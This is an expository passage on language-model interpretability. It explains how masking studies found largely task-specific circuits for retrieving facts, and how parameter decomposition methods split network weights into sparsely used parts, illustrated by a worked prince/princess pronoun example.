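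### One fact in several tasks

A language model can use the fact that Paris is the capital of France to answer an open question, fill in a blank, pick from a list or judge a statement. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, asked whether it uses the same parts of the network each time. They trained a separate mask for every combination of a fact and a task. The masks cover MLP neurons and attention heads instead of single weights, and training selects a small set of them that meets three conditions:

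- **Necessity.** Deleting the set brings the probability of the correct answer down to chance.
- **Sufficiency.** When placeholder letters replace "France" in the prompt, restoring the original activations of this set alone brings the answer back.
- **Specificity.** Neither intervention affects the same fact on other tasks, or other facts on the same task.

They tested the masks on new wordings of the questions, and their specificity on facts not used in training. For the official languages of countries in OLMo-2-7B, deleting a set lowered accuracy by 29 to 89 percent on its own fact and task, and by at most 8 percent elsewhere. Restoring its activations recovered 69 to 102 percent of the accuracy lost to the placeholders. In the larger Gemma-2-27B, deleting a set lowered accuracy by 10 to 93 percent on the target and by at most 2 percent elsewhere.

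Elhelo and colleagues use the specificity results to argue against a simple alternative, in which the model stores each fact once and reads it out with separate machinery for each task. Under that alternative, deleting a stored fact should damage it on every task, and deleting the machinery for one task should damage every fact on that task, but neither happened.

In the main experiment, two tasks could not use the same neuron or head for one fact. Without this rule, the sets selected for different tasks were still nearly disjoint, with an average Jaccard index of 0.05 for neurons, compared with 0.004 for random sets from the same layers. But the training also favours low overlap, because it penalizes any neuron whose removal harms the same fact on another task. If a model had both a store shared between tasks and some neurons specific to each task, the search would select the specific neurons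 and leave out the store. The results therefore show that task-specific parts exist, but they don't rule out important shared ones.

Some evidence doesn't depend on the masks. Elhelo and colleagues followed 230 facts through the training of OLMo-3-7B. If the model stored each fact in a single place, a fact it could already retrieve on one task should be retrievable on any other task it had learned. This prediction failed in 47.9 percent of 1,031 cases. However, they counted the model as competent at a task once it could retrieve a quarter of the facts, so some failures may have occurred because the model hadn't learned the task well.

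The model can also retrieve a fact in more than one way. In Gemma-2-9B, when the task was to name the country of a landmark, deleting the task's own sets lowered accuracy by 20 to 72 percent if the model answered directly, but by only 12 to 30 percent if it wrote out its reasoning first. Deleting the most damaging set from another task lowered accuracy by at most 8 percent for direct answers, but by 11 to 31 percent with reasoning. So the degree of sharing between two tasks can depend on how the model produces its answer.

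### Splitting the weights into parts

Masks can separate two tasks only if the tasks use different weights, neurons or heads. In the earlier example with inputs (1, 1) on task A and (1, −1) on task B, any mask has to keep both weights, 7 and 3, on both tasks. But the pair of weights is also a sum of two vectors:

(7, 3) = 5 · (1, 1) + 2 · (1, −1)

The second vector contributes 2 − 2 = 0 on task A, and the first contributes 5 − 5 = 0 on task B, so the network needs only the first vector for task A and only the second for task B.

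Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition to find such parts automatically. It writes the list of all the network's weights as a sum of lists of the same length, the parameter components:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

Training aims to make the components add up to the original weights, to need as few of them as possible on any one input, and to keep each one simple, meaning it involves few layers and few directions within a layer. For every input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output. It then adds up only the k components with the largest contributions and trains them to reproduce the whole network's output.

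A component can span many layers. If a network has stored the fact that the sky is blue, Braun and colleagues expect one direction in weight space to hold it, even if the weights involved are scattered. Deleting that component should change the output only on inputs where the network uses the fact.

They tested the method on small networks whose correct decomposition was known in advance. In one, 40 features shared 10 dimensions in superposition. The recovered components pointed in almost exactly the right directions, with an average cosine of 0.996, but were about 6 percent too short. In another, 50 neurons computed 100 functions. The method found a component for each function, though some components also contained a small part of a second function.

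Larger networks were out of reach, partly because every component needs as much memory as the whole network. The method was also very sensitive to k, which nobody knows in advance for a real model, and gradients can estimate contributions badly. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the large components with small ones inside each weight matrix:

W ≈ Σ U_c V_cᵀ

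Each part reads one pattern, V, and writes another, U, as in the earlier example of superposition in a weight matrix. For a 768-by-768 matrix, a part is specified by 1,536 numbers instead of 589,824. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows, so the method can separate computations in superposition.

A second, smaller network learns to predict how important each part is on each input, as a number g between 0 and 1. The method multiplies each part by a random number between g and 1 and trains the resulting network to match the original network's output. A part with g = 1 stays intact, and lower values of g allow more of the part to be removed, up to all of it at g = 0. A penalty on g pushes it toward 0 for as many parts as possible.

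*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes local loss landscape decomposition as a search for sparsely used directions in weight space that reconstruct the gradients for individual examples. This makes the method closer to Fisher scores, which use the same gradients.

### Deleting parts in any combination

The latest version, in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), searches for the most harmful way to delete the supposedly unimportant parts and trains the decomposition to withstand it. Deleting all of these parts together is not a sufficient test, because the network may be using two parts that cancel each other. Removing both would then leave the output unchanged, but removing only one would change it.

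The stricter test also rules out decompositions that only memorize. Such a decomposition could have a separate part for each training input that produces the right output on that input alone, and treat all the other parts as unimportant. This would reveal nothing about the network, yet it would give the right output whenever the other parts were all deleted. It would fail if some of them stayed switched on.

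Another problem in the example of the weights 7 and 3 is that nothing so far favors splitting the vector (7, 3). The undivided vector already counts as a single simple part, and using one part on every input is no worse than using a different single part on each task. To encourage the split, Bushnaq and colleagues add a penalty that grows with how often a part is used. A part with an importance of 1 on each of n inputs adds log₂(1 + n) to the penalty on each of them. With 1,000 inputs, half from each task, the average penalty is log₂ 1,001, or about 9.97, for the undivided vector, and log₂ 501, or about 8.97, for two parts used on 500 inputs each.

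They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They decomposed 24 weight matrices, but not the embeddings, into about 10,000 active parts, and found that the model used an average of 205 of these parts at each position in a text.

The decomposition is far from perfect. Keeping only the parts with an importance above 0.5 raises the loss from the original model's 2.71 to 3.02, a level the original reached after 8 percent of its training. The decomposition also has limited resistance to harmful deletions. After 20 steps of searching for the worst combination, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83, but after 160 steps it was 25. Bushnaq and colleagues don't aim for complete resistance, because a strong search can also exploit faint interference from parts that hardly matter.

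### When two tasks use the same part

Saying that two tasks use the same part is a stronger claim than saying they are sensitive to the same weights. Fisher sensitivity concerns tiny changes, while a part's importance depends on the effect of deleting some or all of it. Each part also reads one direction and writes another, so two tasks that use the same part share both directions. An invertible change of coordinates inside an attention head doesn't change which parts a task uses. It turns the part UVᵀ into (MU)Vᵀ for some matrix M, and deleting the same parts still gives the same outputs.

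The best worked example compares two prompts rather than two whole tasks. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586, and after "The prince lost", it gives "his" 0.512. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the parts of the model that each prediction needs and found 150 for the princess prompt and 160 for the prince prompt. The two sets share 95 parts at the same positions, for a Jaccard index of 0.44.

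The shared parts include a pathway that responds to the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely. A separate pathway, absent from the prince's set, carries the information that the princess is female to the position of the verb. Deleting one part of this second pathway from the full model changes the top prediction for the princess to "his". Tracing these pathways is much more informative than computing an overlap score, because it shows which step the predictions share and where they differ. But the comparison doesn't include an unrelated prompt, and at least one part in the princess's set is important on almost every token, so some of the overlap probably comes from general-purpose parts.

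The same example shows how masks can mislead. When the researchers looked for the smallest set of parts that could predict "her", without testing harmful deletions, they found six. These gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than in the full model, but the probability fell below 0.0005 with the worst partial deletions of the remaining parts. The six parts are enough to produce the answer, but many others normally help to suppress competing words. Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem affects much of the work that identifies subnetworks by masking. Even their set of 150 parts is incomplete, since the same test lowers the probability of "her" to 0.443.

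Parameter decomposition assumes that a network's weights are a sum of parts, and that the network needs only a few of them at a time. It also relies on a particular idea of simplicity, and Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no reason to think theirs is the best. Each part belongs to a single weight matrix, so a mechanism that spans several layers has to be assembled from parts afterwards. The method Bushnaq and colleagues use to group parts considers only which ones are important at the same position in the text, so it could miss a mechanism that works across positions.

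A shared part can also play different roles in the two tasks. The signed and absolute temperature tasks, for example, would use the same parts, because taking the absolute value uses no weights. In some of Bushnaq and colleagues' decompositions, a single part similarly seemed to serve two unrelated computations, one when its input was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative. The penalty on frequent use is meant to split such parts, but one part in the princess's pathway still responds to both scientific text and women's names.
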